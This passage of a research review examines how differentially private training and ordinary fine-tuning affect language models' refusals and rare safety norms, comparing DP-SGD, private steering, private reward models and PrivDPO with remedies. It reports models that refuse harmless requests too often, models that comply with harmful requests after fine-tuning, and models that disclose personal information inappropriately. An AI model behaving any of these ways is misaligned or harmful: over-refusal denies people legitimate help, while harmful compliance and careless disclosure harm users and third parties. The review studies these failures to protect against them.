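The number of parameters explains much of this. With a clipping limit of 1, a noise multiplier of 0.37 and 3 billion parameters, the noise added at each step has a total length of about 20,000, while the summed gradient from a batch of 64 pairs has a length of at most 64. Changing the clipping limit to 0.1, 10 or 100 did not clearly improve results.

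But the failure may also be partly due to tuning. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, used DP-SGD as a baseline on the same Anthropic data and lost much less. They trained Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers and then with DPO, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred ones in the test set. The DPO stage raised the win rate by 6.7 points without privacy, by 5.6 at ε = 8 and by 5.2 at ε = 0.5. Jiang and colleagues report that DP-SGD failed on Pythia-2.8B too, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues used the standard rate for ordinary DPO, whereas Gao and Yang searched for a rate that suited private training and chose one 20 times higher.

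If the pessimistic result is typical, the model barely learns even the most common preferences under private training, so it won't learn a rare norm. If the optimistic result is typical, the model learns common preferences with little loss, but we still don't know whether it learns rare ones.

### Steering a model with a private average

A developer can avoid adding noise to the model's parameters by changing its activations instead. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PSA*, did this with steering. They took questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed a target behavior. They ran both answers through the model, subtracted the activations for the answer without the behavior from those for the answer with it, and averaged the differences over all the questions. Adding this average to the activations while the model writes pushes it toward the target behavior.

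The private version limited each difference to a length of 1 and added Gaussian noise to the average in each of five middle layers of the model. One record is a question with both its answers. The developer can reuse the noisy average for any number of queries.

Goel and colleagues' study is the only one of the six that reports refusals separately. It also covers corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. The researchers tested four chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on seven behaviors, some of them undesirable, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table shows how often Llama-2 7B chose the target answer to multiple-choice questions as the noise increased. The ε values apply to the lowest noise level.

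| Target behavior | Demonstrations | Total ε | Noise 0.02 (%) | Noise 0.04 (%) | Noise 0.06 (%) | Noise 0.08 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 408 | 4.7 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 6.6 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 360 | 5.4 | 29.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 28.4 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 2.0 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 66.4 | 61.3 | 60.3 |

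Refusal held up better than most behaviors. However, each noise level was the same for every behavior, so those with fewer demonstrations got a weaker privacy guarantee instead of more noise. Because ε is inversely proportional to the noise here, one can estimate how an equal guarantee would affect accuracy. Lowering refusal to ε = 2 would require noise of about 0.047 and reduce accuracy by less than 1 point. Corrigibility would need noise of about 0.066 and would lose about 4 points, which is modest for a behavior with only 290 demonstrations.

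These models had already learned to refuse, though, and steering added little. GPT-4 rated how strongly Llama's written answers refused on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 7.86 without steering, 7.98 with ordinary steering and 7.88 with private steering. For corrigibility, private steering scored higher than ordinary steering (5.42 versus 4.94), which suggests that differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

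Steering is also badly suited to edge-case norms. It shifts the model's behavior in the same direction on every query, so it can make refusals more likely in general but can't teach the model to make an exception in one kind of emergency. The refusal questions were straightforward, such as how to steal money online.

### Putting the noise in the reward model

Cho and Sun also leave the language model's parameters alone. They train only the reward model privately, with the whole record as the privacy unit. The original language model then writes several answers, and the private reward model picks the best. By the post-processing rule, this costs no further privacy. The ideal policy that it approximates is

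π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(η · r(x, a))

where π₀ is the original model, r(x, a) is the learned reward for answer a to prompt x, and η sets how strongly to follow the reward. Cho and Sun prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual error from having limited data. In tests on Anthropic's data with Gemma-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, their method aligned the model better than earlier private methods at every budget they tried.

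For refusals, the advantage is that the noise doesn't change the behavior already in π₀. But the reward model can select a refusal only if the original model generates one. If the original model refuses a certain request 1% of the time and writes 16 answers, the chance that at least one is a refusal is only about 15%. And if the reward model failed to learn the rare norm, it may score a refusal below an answer that looks more helpful.

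Gao and Yang use private reward models to create an artificial preference dataset, on which a developer can train any model by any method. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's.
2. Privately reduce these differences to the 20 dimensions in which they vary most.
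3. Privately sort the records into five clusters, which should correspond to different tastes.
4. Train a small reward model for each cluster with DP-SGD.
5. Take public prompts, have a language model write five answers to each, and let one of the reward models pick the best and the worst as a new preference pair.

The noise does much less damage here because each reward model has only 20 parameters. On the Anthropic data at ε = 2, the noise has a length of about 2.5C per step, while a batch of four records can contribute up to 4C.

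The artificial data worked better than the real data. At ε = 2, Pythia-2.8B reached a win rate of 56.5%, compared with 37.0% for private training on the real records and 38.7% for non-private training on them. But most of this improvement probably came from the answers written by a Llama chat model rather than from the private preferences. The win rate was already 55.2% before the DPO stage, and it hardly depended on ε, ranging from 55.1% at ε = 0.5 to 57.5% without privacy. However, Gao and Yang found that their method still beat private training on real data when both used the same prompts or the same answer-writing model.

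The algorithm's design is a problem for rare norms because it limits privacy loss by discarding any cluster with less than a ninth of the data, or about 17,900 records in the Anthropic dataset. A norm with 50 examples therefore can't have its own reward model. Its examples either join a larger cluster, where other preferences outweigh them, or are discarded with a small one. The reduction to 20 dimensions may remove the norm earlier, since 50 records out of 160,800 account for little of the variation. The trained model can still learn such a norm from the public prompts if the Llama model that answers them already follows it, but a norm that exists only in the private data will probably be lost.

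### PrivDPO: noise along a single line

Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, reduces the noise further by hiding only which answer the annotator chose. It assumes that the prompts and answers are public. The privacy unit is that one choice, and the guarantee is pure DP (δ = 0).

Only one line in the space of parameters needs noise, as the gradient of the DPO loss shows. For a single pair it is

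−β · ψ · v, with v = ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)

The vector v is the direction that makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The pair's weight, ψ, starts at 0.5 and falls toward 0 as the model learns the preference.

Now suppose the annotator had chosen the other answer. The direction would become −v and the weight 1 − ψ, so the gradient would be

−β · (1 − ψ) · (−v) = −β · (ψ − 1) · v

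Both gradients lie on the same line. An attacker who knows the text can work out v, so the only secret is whether the number in front of it is ψ or ψ − 1. DP-SGD protects the whole record, including the text that determines v, and therefore has to add noise in billions of directions. PrivDPO has to disguise a single number, which it does by replacing ψ at random:

- with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), by ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1)
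- otherwise, by ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1)

If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the same two values would have their probabilities swapped. The ratio between those probabilities is e^ε, the most the guarantee allows. At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the method uses 1.08 for 73% of pairs and −1.08 for 27%. The negative values push the model the wrong way, but both values are about twice the usual size, so the average is still 0.5.

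This last property sets PrivDPO apart from randomized response, an older technique that flips some of the choices and then trains as usual. At ε = 1, randomized response also flips 27% of the choices, but the average coefficient of v becomes ψ − 0.27. Learning therefore stalls when ψ falls to 0.27, when the model has only partly learned the preference.

In practice, PrivDPO multiplies each pair's loss by a random number. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each pair and takes only slightly longer than ordinary DPO, so Jiang and colleagues could train models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Anthropic data. The reward margin measures how much more the training raised the probability of the preferred answers than that of the rejected ones.

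| Method | ε | What it protects | Reward margin | Test pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 16 | Whole record | 0.01 | 55 |
| Randomized response | 1 | Choice only | 0.109 | 60.3 |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | Choice only | 0.154 | 59.4 |
| PrivDPO | 1 | Choice only | 0.316 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | none | Nothing | 0.393 | 64.8 |

GPT-4.1 also compared written answers from three models, each trained once with PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 and once with ordinary DPO. On the Anthropic data, the PrivDPO versions won 40% to 49% of the comparisons. The attack on annotators' choices gained less than 1 point from PrivDPO on these data, compared with almost 10 points from ordinary DPO.

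PrivDPO should also preserve rare norms better than DP-SGD does. It doesn't clip, so a pair that the model still gets wrong keeps its full weight. Its noise comes from the training pairs, so a direction that few pairs affect receives little noise. Suppose k pairs teach a norm, they all share the same v, and ψ is 0.5. Together they contribute 0.5k on average, and at ε = 1 the noise is about 0.96√k. The signal-to-noise ratio then reaches 3 with about 33 pairs, or about 140 at ε = 0.5, however many parameters the model has.

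This estimate is optimistic because other pairs add noise along the norm's direction whenever they overlap with it. If each of 160,000 other pairs has a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with that direction, together they add as much noise as 400 further pairs would. The ratio for 33 pairs then drops from 3 to about 0.8. Repeating the data also weakens the privacy guarantee, because each extra pass adds another ε to the total.

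The stage before DPO can also make the model less safe. Developers usually train first on the preferred answers, but this would reveal which answers were preferred, so Jiang and colleagues train equally on the preferred and rejected ones. In safety data, the rejected answer may be the harmful one, so this stage can train the model to give it. The noisy DPO stage then has to undo that training. This should work for common harms, but a rare harm may appear in too few pairs for it to work.

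### What an average score can hide

A model can completely lose a rare norm without its average score falling. For example, a test of 1,000 prompts might include only 10 that call for that norm.

| Training | Wins on 990 ordinary prompts | Wins on 10 edge cases | Overall win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 495 | 9 | 50.4 |
| Private | 505 | 0 | 50.5 |

The private model looks very slightly better, although it never follows the norm. Even if it had won exactly 495 of the ordinary prompts, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.9 points, which is less than the random variation of about 1.6 points in a test of this size. In a sample of 300 prompts, like the one Chen and colleagues used, a norm that matters in one prompt out of 200 has a 22% chance of never coming up.

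Combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one score hides losses in a similar way. Gao and Yang asked GPT-4o which of two answers was "more helpful and harmless", and Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge both qualities together. A model that became more helpful but less careful could keep the same score. The Anthropic dataset has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness, so separate scores would have been easy to report.

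None of these studies reports separate results for rare categories of harm. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to vary both the number of safety examples and ε. Goel and colleagues come closest, but in their design ε depended on the number of demonstrations, and they did not train the model on those demonstrations.

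## Does private fine-tuning weaken refusals a model already has?

The answer is not yet clear. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, and DP could lessen or worsen this effect. In one published comparison, a privately fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than an ordinary one trained on the same data. But both apparently started from a model without safety training, which had few real refusals to lose.

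Fine-tuning a finished model is the most common way to use DP with language models. A hospital might fine-tune a chat model on patient notes, or a bank might fine-tune one on customer emails.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this damage without DP. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain instructions with answers, GSM8K contains math word problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Each run used LoRA and only 1,600 examples, and was done three times with different random seeds. They then gave every model the same 288 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model complied with, as a range over the three seeds.

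| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 34–59 | 34–58 | 36–43 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 25–26 | 25–32 | 23–34 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 64–68 | 46–52 | 77–92 | 22–25 | 23–28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 18–24 | 10–18 | 14–15 | 5–6 | 2–4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 19–29 | 29–48 | 7–12 | 24–36 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 16–24 | 11–19 | 10–36 | 1–2 | 1 |
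| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 17–22 | 11–17 | 18–20 | 1–2 | 0–3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 13–22 | 16–22 | 14–17 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in all 24 runs, although nothing in the dataset suggests that such requests are acceptable. The math questions in GSM8K and the medical questions in MedQA hardly weakened refusals, except that GSM8K badly weakened OLMo's. The MedQA result is only mildly reassuring for a hospital, because the data used to train a model to answer patients' emails probably look more like Dolly than like an exam.

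Training all the parameters weakened refusals more than using LoRA did. On the three instruction datasets, it raised compliance to 54–84% for Llama and 41–71% for Qwen3-8B. In the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after only 200 examples and by 22 points at the end of training.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the training process itself weakens refusals. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on those answers. This weakened refusals far less than training on the datasets' original answers. Refusals therefore seem to weaken mainly because the model learns something new from the answers, such as a different style or format.

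### Fine-tuned models still recognize harm

A model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and still answers. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

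At the last word of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including the one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, the distance between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models whose refusals had held up. Within a model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

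A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The test was also fairly easy, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Cao and colleagues make no claim about what causes the weaker refusals.

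Still, their results fit the earlier evidence that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps. Private fine-tuning left pretrained knowledge intact in the tests by Ramesh and colleagues, so it may well leave the recognition of harm intact too. The vulnerable part, which DP training would have to protect, is the model's tendency to refuse once it recognizes harm.

### Why DP might protect refusals or damage them

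Differentially private training makes a model learn less from its new data. If learning new answers weakens refusals, a privately trained model should lose fewer refusals. Private training also tends to use large batches and few updates, which leaves less opportunity for refusals to weaken.

How much clipping helps depends on which examples do the harm. Other researchers have traced some of the damage to outliers, harmless examples that differ from the rest of the data. These probably have large gradients, which clipping would shrink the most. But the damage may instead come from every example teaching the model to start answering right away. DP-SGD preserves shared patterns like this best, so a private model that learns its new task well would also learn to answer harmful requests.

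In Cao and colleagues' models, the change occurs just before the answer begins. That location and the speed of the damage both suggest a habit shared across training examples. If so, clipping would offer less protection than one might hope, though it could still remove the part of the damage that comes from outliers.

The noise added during private fine-tuning could also weaken refusals, even if no training example teaches anything harmful. It randomly changes every parameter being trained, including those that refusals depend on.

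### How far can the weights move before refusals fail?

Research on the "safety basin" gives some idea of how much random change a model can tolerate. Peng and colleagues introduced the concept in 2024, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, define it as follows. Let θ be the model's parameters, d₁ and d₂ two random directions of length 1, and S the share of harmful requests that succeed. The basin is the set of distances α and β for which

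S(θ + α·d₁ + β·d₂) ≤ a chosen threshold

Inside the basin, random changes to the parameters hardly affect refusals. Beyond its edge, refusals fail abruptly.

Yang and colleagues found that whether a model keeps refusing depends on the direction its parameters move as well as the distance. They subtracted the parameters of an unaligned Llama-2-7B from those of the aligned version to find the direction in which safety training had moved them. The model still refused after its parameters were moved a long way along this line. Refusals failed after a much shorter distance when the parameters were moved in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful data moves them.

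Penalizing any movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning reduced unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% when a tenth of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. Accuracy on the new task stayed at 84.3%. With no harmful examples, unsafe answers were already rare, and the penalty reduced them from 2.4% to 1.6%.

DP noise is equally likely to point in any direction. In a model with n trained parameters, a random step typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any one direction. Cao and colleagues' LoRA setup trains about 14 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, so only about 1/3,700 of the noise's length would lie along the harmful direction. If noise damages refusals, it probably does so because of its total size.

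Random changes to a model are safe within limits, even though their directions are almost at right angles to alignment (Yang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.008). Being at right angles therefore can't be dangerous in itself, although Yang and colleagues argue that the danger lies in such directions. A few particular directions must cause most of the damage, which suggests that noise is less harmful than an equally large change learned from bad data.

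The size of the noise depends heavily on the learning rate. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update to roughly the size of the learning rate, even when the gradient is small. Clipping alone therefore does not keep the model close to its starting weights.

If every update pushes a parameter the same way, 200 steps move it by up to 200 times the learning rate. If the updates are pure noise, they partly cancel out and move it by about √200, or 14, times the learning rate. At equal learning rates, noise is thus a fairly small disturbance. But private training can need a much higher rate. Gao and Yang, for example, chose one 20 times the standard rate for private DPO. At 20 times the rate, noise alone would move each parameter by about 280 times the ordinary learning rate, which is further than 200 perfectly consistent ordinary steps could. (This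 is a crude estimate. In real training, later batches correct some of the noise, and developers usually lower the rate toward the end.)

There is little research to check this against. Fraser and colleagues note that the effects of the learning rate and the optimizer on safety are largely unexplored. Evidence on the length of training is contradictory. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers became more common or stayed at the same raised level over five passes through the data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used different models and datasets and found that safety usually got worse in the first pass or two and then improved, so a short private run could end near the point where safety is worst.

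### A private model that refused less often

The most direct evidence on DP comes from *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 models, each with a defense against one kind of risk, to see how the defense affected other risks. One was a Llama-2-7B model that other researchers had fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 8 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Meng and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same cases without DP, and also tested the pretrained Llama-2-7B.

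| Measure | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned without DP | Fine-tuned with DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused (%) | 69.1 | 72.8 | 85.1 |
| Questions built on stereotypes not refused (%) | 36.0 | 53.7 | 72.0 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 79.6 | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| Average toxicity of answers (0 to 1) | 0.210 | 0.134 | 0.132 |

The private model refused fewer harmful requests than the ordinary one, a statistically significant difference of 12 percentage points. It also refused more harmless requests, but that score varied more between test runs, and by a rough calculation the increase is only borderline significant. Toxicity was practically the same for both models.

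Meng and colleagues compared the private model with both the pretrained model and an ordinarily fine-tuned one, which lets them separate the effect of DP from the effect of fine-tuning on court cases. Fine-tuning accounts for about 4 points of the increase in unrefused harmful requests, and DP for about 12. The private model also ended up further from the pretrained model than the ordinary model did on all three measures of refusal. One would expect the opposite if DP keeps a model close to its starting point.

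These models can't show how private fine-tuning affects an aligned model. Their names suggest that both started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B rather than its chat version. Their scores support this, since a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on news questions refused all but 2.4% of the same harmful requests.

The scores are also hard to interpret. An automatic classifier looked for refusals, and any other answer to a harmful request counted against the model, even text that ignored the request. If DP made the model's writing less coherent, its score could get worse without the model becoming more willing to help. Incoherence wouldn't explain why the model also seemed to refuse more harmless requests, but those figures look doubtful. The pretrained model was scored as refusing 80% of harmless requests and only 31% of harmful ones. A model with no safety training is unlikely to behave like that,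 so the classifier may have mistaken other text for refusals.

Meng and colleagues also tested only one model of each kind. They repeated the test five times, generating the answers with different random choices each time, so the significance test shows that these two models differ. It can't show that another private training run would have the same effect.

Their results for another privacy method show the risk of relying on one model. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to forget chosen data, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B did not refuse from 37% to 50%. NPO lowered that share from 47% to 41% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 19% to 16% in Gemma-2-2B. These models had safety training, but they did not test DP on them.

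### Why safety scores are hard to compare

Incoherent answers are a general problem in testing fine-tuned models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these answers unsafe. The share of answers labeled unsafe rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B. Those models had become worse at writing answers, but the classifier's labels made them look less safe.

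Other scoring rules have the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues' judge labeled incoherent text separately and did not count it as compliance, so a model that produced only gibberish would look perfectly safe. Suppose an ordinary model complies with 18 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest, while a private model responds to 30 with gibberish and complies with 14 of the other 70. The private model scores better, at 14% instead of 18%, yet it complied with 20% of the requests it answered coherently. Private training often reduces capability, so this rule could easily make a private model look safer than it is.

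The choice of test and judge can also reverse a conclusion. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. For Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on Alpaca, one judge found fewer harmful answers as training went on, while another found more compliance. Both judges could be right, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving a harmful answer.

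Results also vary widely between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times with the same settings. After four passes, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, results from the three seeds typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

One private model and one ordinary model are far too few to detect a moderate effect of DP. A 5-point range across three runs implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. A researcher would then need six or seven runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. For OLMo on Dolly, where the three seeds ranged from 29% to 48%, the same test would need about 75 of each.

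A fair comparison must also account for how well each model learned its new task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by accuracy on that task and reporting coherence alongside safety. This matters even more with DP. If a private model keeps its refusals only because it has barely learned to summarize patient notes, the hospital could get the same result by stopping ordinary training early. DP would usefully protect refusals only if the private model refused more often than an ordinary one that was equally good at the task.

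### Norms about personal information

Even a reliable test of refusals can miss the loss of other norms. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied whether models share personal information only where appropriate. For example, an assistant with access to a user's medical records should mention them to the user's doctor but not to a colleague trying to schedule a meeting.

Researchers wrote 3,000 office tasks with two equally effective answers to each. In one version, the assistant asked before using emails or files from another context, and in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. Neither version contained a privacy violation. They fine-tuned six models on each version, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 situations in which a model must decide whether to share something. Accuracy fell by an average of 70% of its original value after training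 on the version in which the assistant did not ask, and by less than 1.5% after training on the other.

Ordinary datasets had a smaller but still serious effect. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on PrivacyLens.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional experiences | −24.3 | −20.4 |
| The same, with unrelated demographic details added | −33.3 | −22.1 |
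| The same, with demographic and financial details added | −28.5 | −24.2 |
| Customer support conversations | −17.1 | −18.9 |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2 | −18.8 |

Fine-tuning on GSM8K again did almost no harm. For the models trained on emotional conversations or customer support, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent carries out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%, and general reasoning stayed the same or improved. A developer who ran only the usual safety tests would not have noticed a problem.

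This is worrying for hospitals and banks, whose data combine customer conversations with personal and financial details. Goel and colleagues used only standard fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether DP would help. It might help somewhat if a few examples cause much of the damage. When the researchers removed the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed the model furthest from protecting privacy, the loss fell from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% in GPT-4.1-mini. Clipping might limit the influence of such examples, but only if they have unusually large gradients.

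More than half of the loss remained, however, which suggests that many examples teach the model the same thing: to use whatever information is available. DP would do little to stop a model from learning that. The DP guarantee also doesn't cover information that a model receives after training. A hospital could fine-tune an assistant with strong protection for past patients' records, and the assistant could still disclose a new patient's diagnosis to the wrong person.

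## What can developers do to keep rare safety behaviors?

The best remedy is usually to leave safety examples outside the privacy guarantee and train on them without clipping or noise. This works when developers wrote the examples themselves. If a norm appears only in real users' conversations, developers need examples of it from many people. Changes to DP-SGD can also help, but less than their headline results suggest. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, census data and tests of stereotypes, and almost none of it concerns refusals.

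### Leaving safety data outside the guarantee

If an employee invents a dangerous request and writes a refusal to it, the example contains no one's private data, so adding noise would protect no one. *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (2019) studies the formal version of this idea, called semi-private learning. In this setting, the DP inequality must hold only when a private record changes, and public records can have any amount of influence.

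The simplest approach is to finish the private training and then run ordinary safety training on the exempt examples. The second stage can repair refusals that the first stage damaged, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee because of the post-processing rule.

A developer can also mix the two kinds of data in every training step:

update = α · g_public + (1 − α) · g_private

Here g_public is the plain average gradient of the exempt examples, and g_private is the clipped and noisy gradient from DP-SGD. The analysis in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) puts the best α strictly between 0 and 1, so both kinds of data help. One rule sets α to the public data's share of all records. This would suit safety data badly, because with 500 safety examples and 100,000 private records, α would be only about 0.5%. The noise in g_private would also keep disturbing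 the model until the last step, so training on the safety data after DP-SGD seems better.

Even a few examples learned without added noise can help. In *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision* (2022), image models that learned from a few labeled public examples did better than models trained privately on a much larger dataset. Using both kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

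Developers can easily leak private information when choosing which public safety examples to train on. If a developer picks the 500 examples from a large library that most resemble users' messages, the choice reveals something about those messages, even though the examples are public. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) solves a similar problem by using DP-SGD to choose how much weight each public dataset gets, so that one privacy guarantee covers both the choice and the later fine-tuning.

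### Is such a model still private?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model private when the guarantee covers only part of its training data. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' chats at ε = 0.1, a very strict privacy budget. A user named Peter W. types his name, and the model responds with his phone number. The company can truthfully reply that it protected the chats and that the number came from GPT-2's pretraining data. Peter W. is a real person whose number GPT-2 memorized. The researchers fear that such cases will make people distrust DP even when it covers all the training data.

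Tramèr and colleagues mainly criticize the use of text scraped from the web. They accept data that is entirely non-sensitive or that people have knowingly agreed to share. Invented safety examples are non-sensitive, but a safety dataset may also contain private records, such as logged attempts to misuse a chatbot or a contractor's account of their own suicidal crisis. Consent can also be narrower than it seems. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people who agree to share data "to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see it, but not every other user.

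A developer can answer much of the objection by stating exactly what the privacy guarantee covers, for example "ε = 2 for each customer's messages, and no guarantee for 3,000 examples written by our staff".

The remedy fails when the norm comes from private conversations. Suppose a support service learns from its users that advice about leaving a violent partner can be dangerous if the partner reads the user's phone. Staff could turn this into a general rule and invent new examples of it. That would remove names and details, but it wouldn't be differentially private. If the rule came from a single conversation, it would reveal something about that conversation. Requiring the same problem to appear in, say, 20 users' conversations reduces the risk but doesn't provide a formal guarantee. Protecting only the annotators' choices wouldn't help, because the sensitive part is the conversation.

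Invented examples may also differ too much from real ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite an image model trained on web data that scored 59.6% on a medical task, barely better than guessing. Likewise, people in a crisis may write quite differently from how staff imagine they would.

### Adding more examples

When the privacy guarantee must cover the safety examples, the most dependable remedy is to collect more of them from different people. Their gradients add up while the noise stays the same, and each person keeps the same guarantee because nobody contributes more than before.

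Repeating a single record strengthens the lesson but weakens the privacy guarantee of the person it came from. Ten nurses who each contribute one conversation at ε = 1 each keep that guarantee, but if one nurse's conversation appears as ten separate records, her guarantee weakens to about ε = 10. The factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. If the privacy unit were the person rather than the record, her guarantee would stay at ε = 1, but the repetition would add little to the lesson.

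If a language model paraphrases one user's conversation into fifty varied examples, those examples should also count as one record because they all derive from that user. A developer can do this by averaging the gradients of the fifty versions before clipping.

Judging by Amulet's experiment, a model could need hundreds or thousands of examples to learn an arbitrary rule, and a developer may never find that many real cases of a rare emergency. Adding more plain refusals can also worsen over-refusal, so the new examples should give reasons and include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

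### Separate clipping limits for each group

Xu and colleagues designed a version of DP-SGD, called DPSGD-F, that raises the clipping limit for groups with long gradients. In each batch, it counts how many of a group's examples have gradients longer than a base limit C₀ and adds noise to the counts. Group k then gets the limit

C_k = C₀ · (1 + the group's share of long gradients / the whole batch's share)

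A group with twice the average share of long gradients gets a limit of 3C₀. The algorithm scales the gradient noise to the largest limit of any group so that the privacy guarantee holds for everyone.

On the handwritten digits, standard DP-SGD with a limit of 1 lowered accuracy on the rare 8s by 68 percentage points. DPSGD-F reduced this loss to 4.3 points, but most of the improvement came from higher limits in general. With a limit of 4 for every digit, standard DP-SGD lost 13.8 points on the 8s and 2.9 points overall, the same overall loss as DPSGD-F. The separate limits therefore account for about 9.5 points of the improvement.

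The noisy counts used only about 0.01 of the total ε, but at the published settings the noise on each count has a typical size of 8, and a batch contained only two or three 8s. The limit for the 8s must have been largely random from step to step, so it isn't obvious why the method worked so well. If a norm appears in 50 of 100,000 records, about seven in eight batches of 256 would contain no example of it.

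Groups also get different levels of protection. If the rare group's limit is 3 and another group's is 2, the rare group gets only the stated ε, while the other gets roughly two-thirds of it, which means stronger privacy.

### Sampling rare examples more often

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, instead change how often each example enters a batch. Their algorithm, DP-IS-SGD, gives an example from group g the sampling probability

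p = p̄ / (m · q_g)

where p̄ is the usual probability, m is the number of groups and q_g is the group's share of the data. On average, every group then makes up an equal part of each batch. The privacy guarantee is the one that DP-SGD would have if it sampled every record as often as those in the smallest group.

They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.9% of the training images. The table shows accuracy on new photographs.

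| Training method | Blond men (%) | Blond women (%) | Other men (%) | Other women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 | 80 | 100 | 97 |
| Ordinary, with equal groups in each batch | 38 | 83 | 99 | 96 |
| DP-SGD | 29 | 74 | 100 | 98 |
| DP-IS-SGD | 85 | 92 | 92 | 91 |

In ordinary training, equal sampling didn't improve accuracy on new photographs of blond men, because the network memorized the ones it trained on. Its accuracy was 100% on those images and 38% on new ones. Under DP, the network couldn't memorize them so easily, and equal sampling improved accuracy on both training and new photographs. For ε between 2 and 12, DP-IS-SGD narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered average accuracy by about 8 points.

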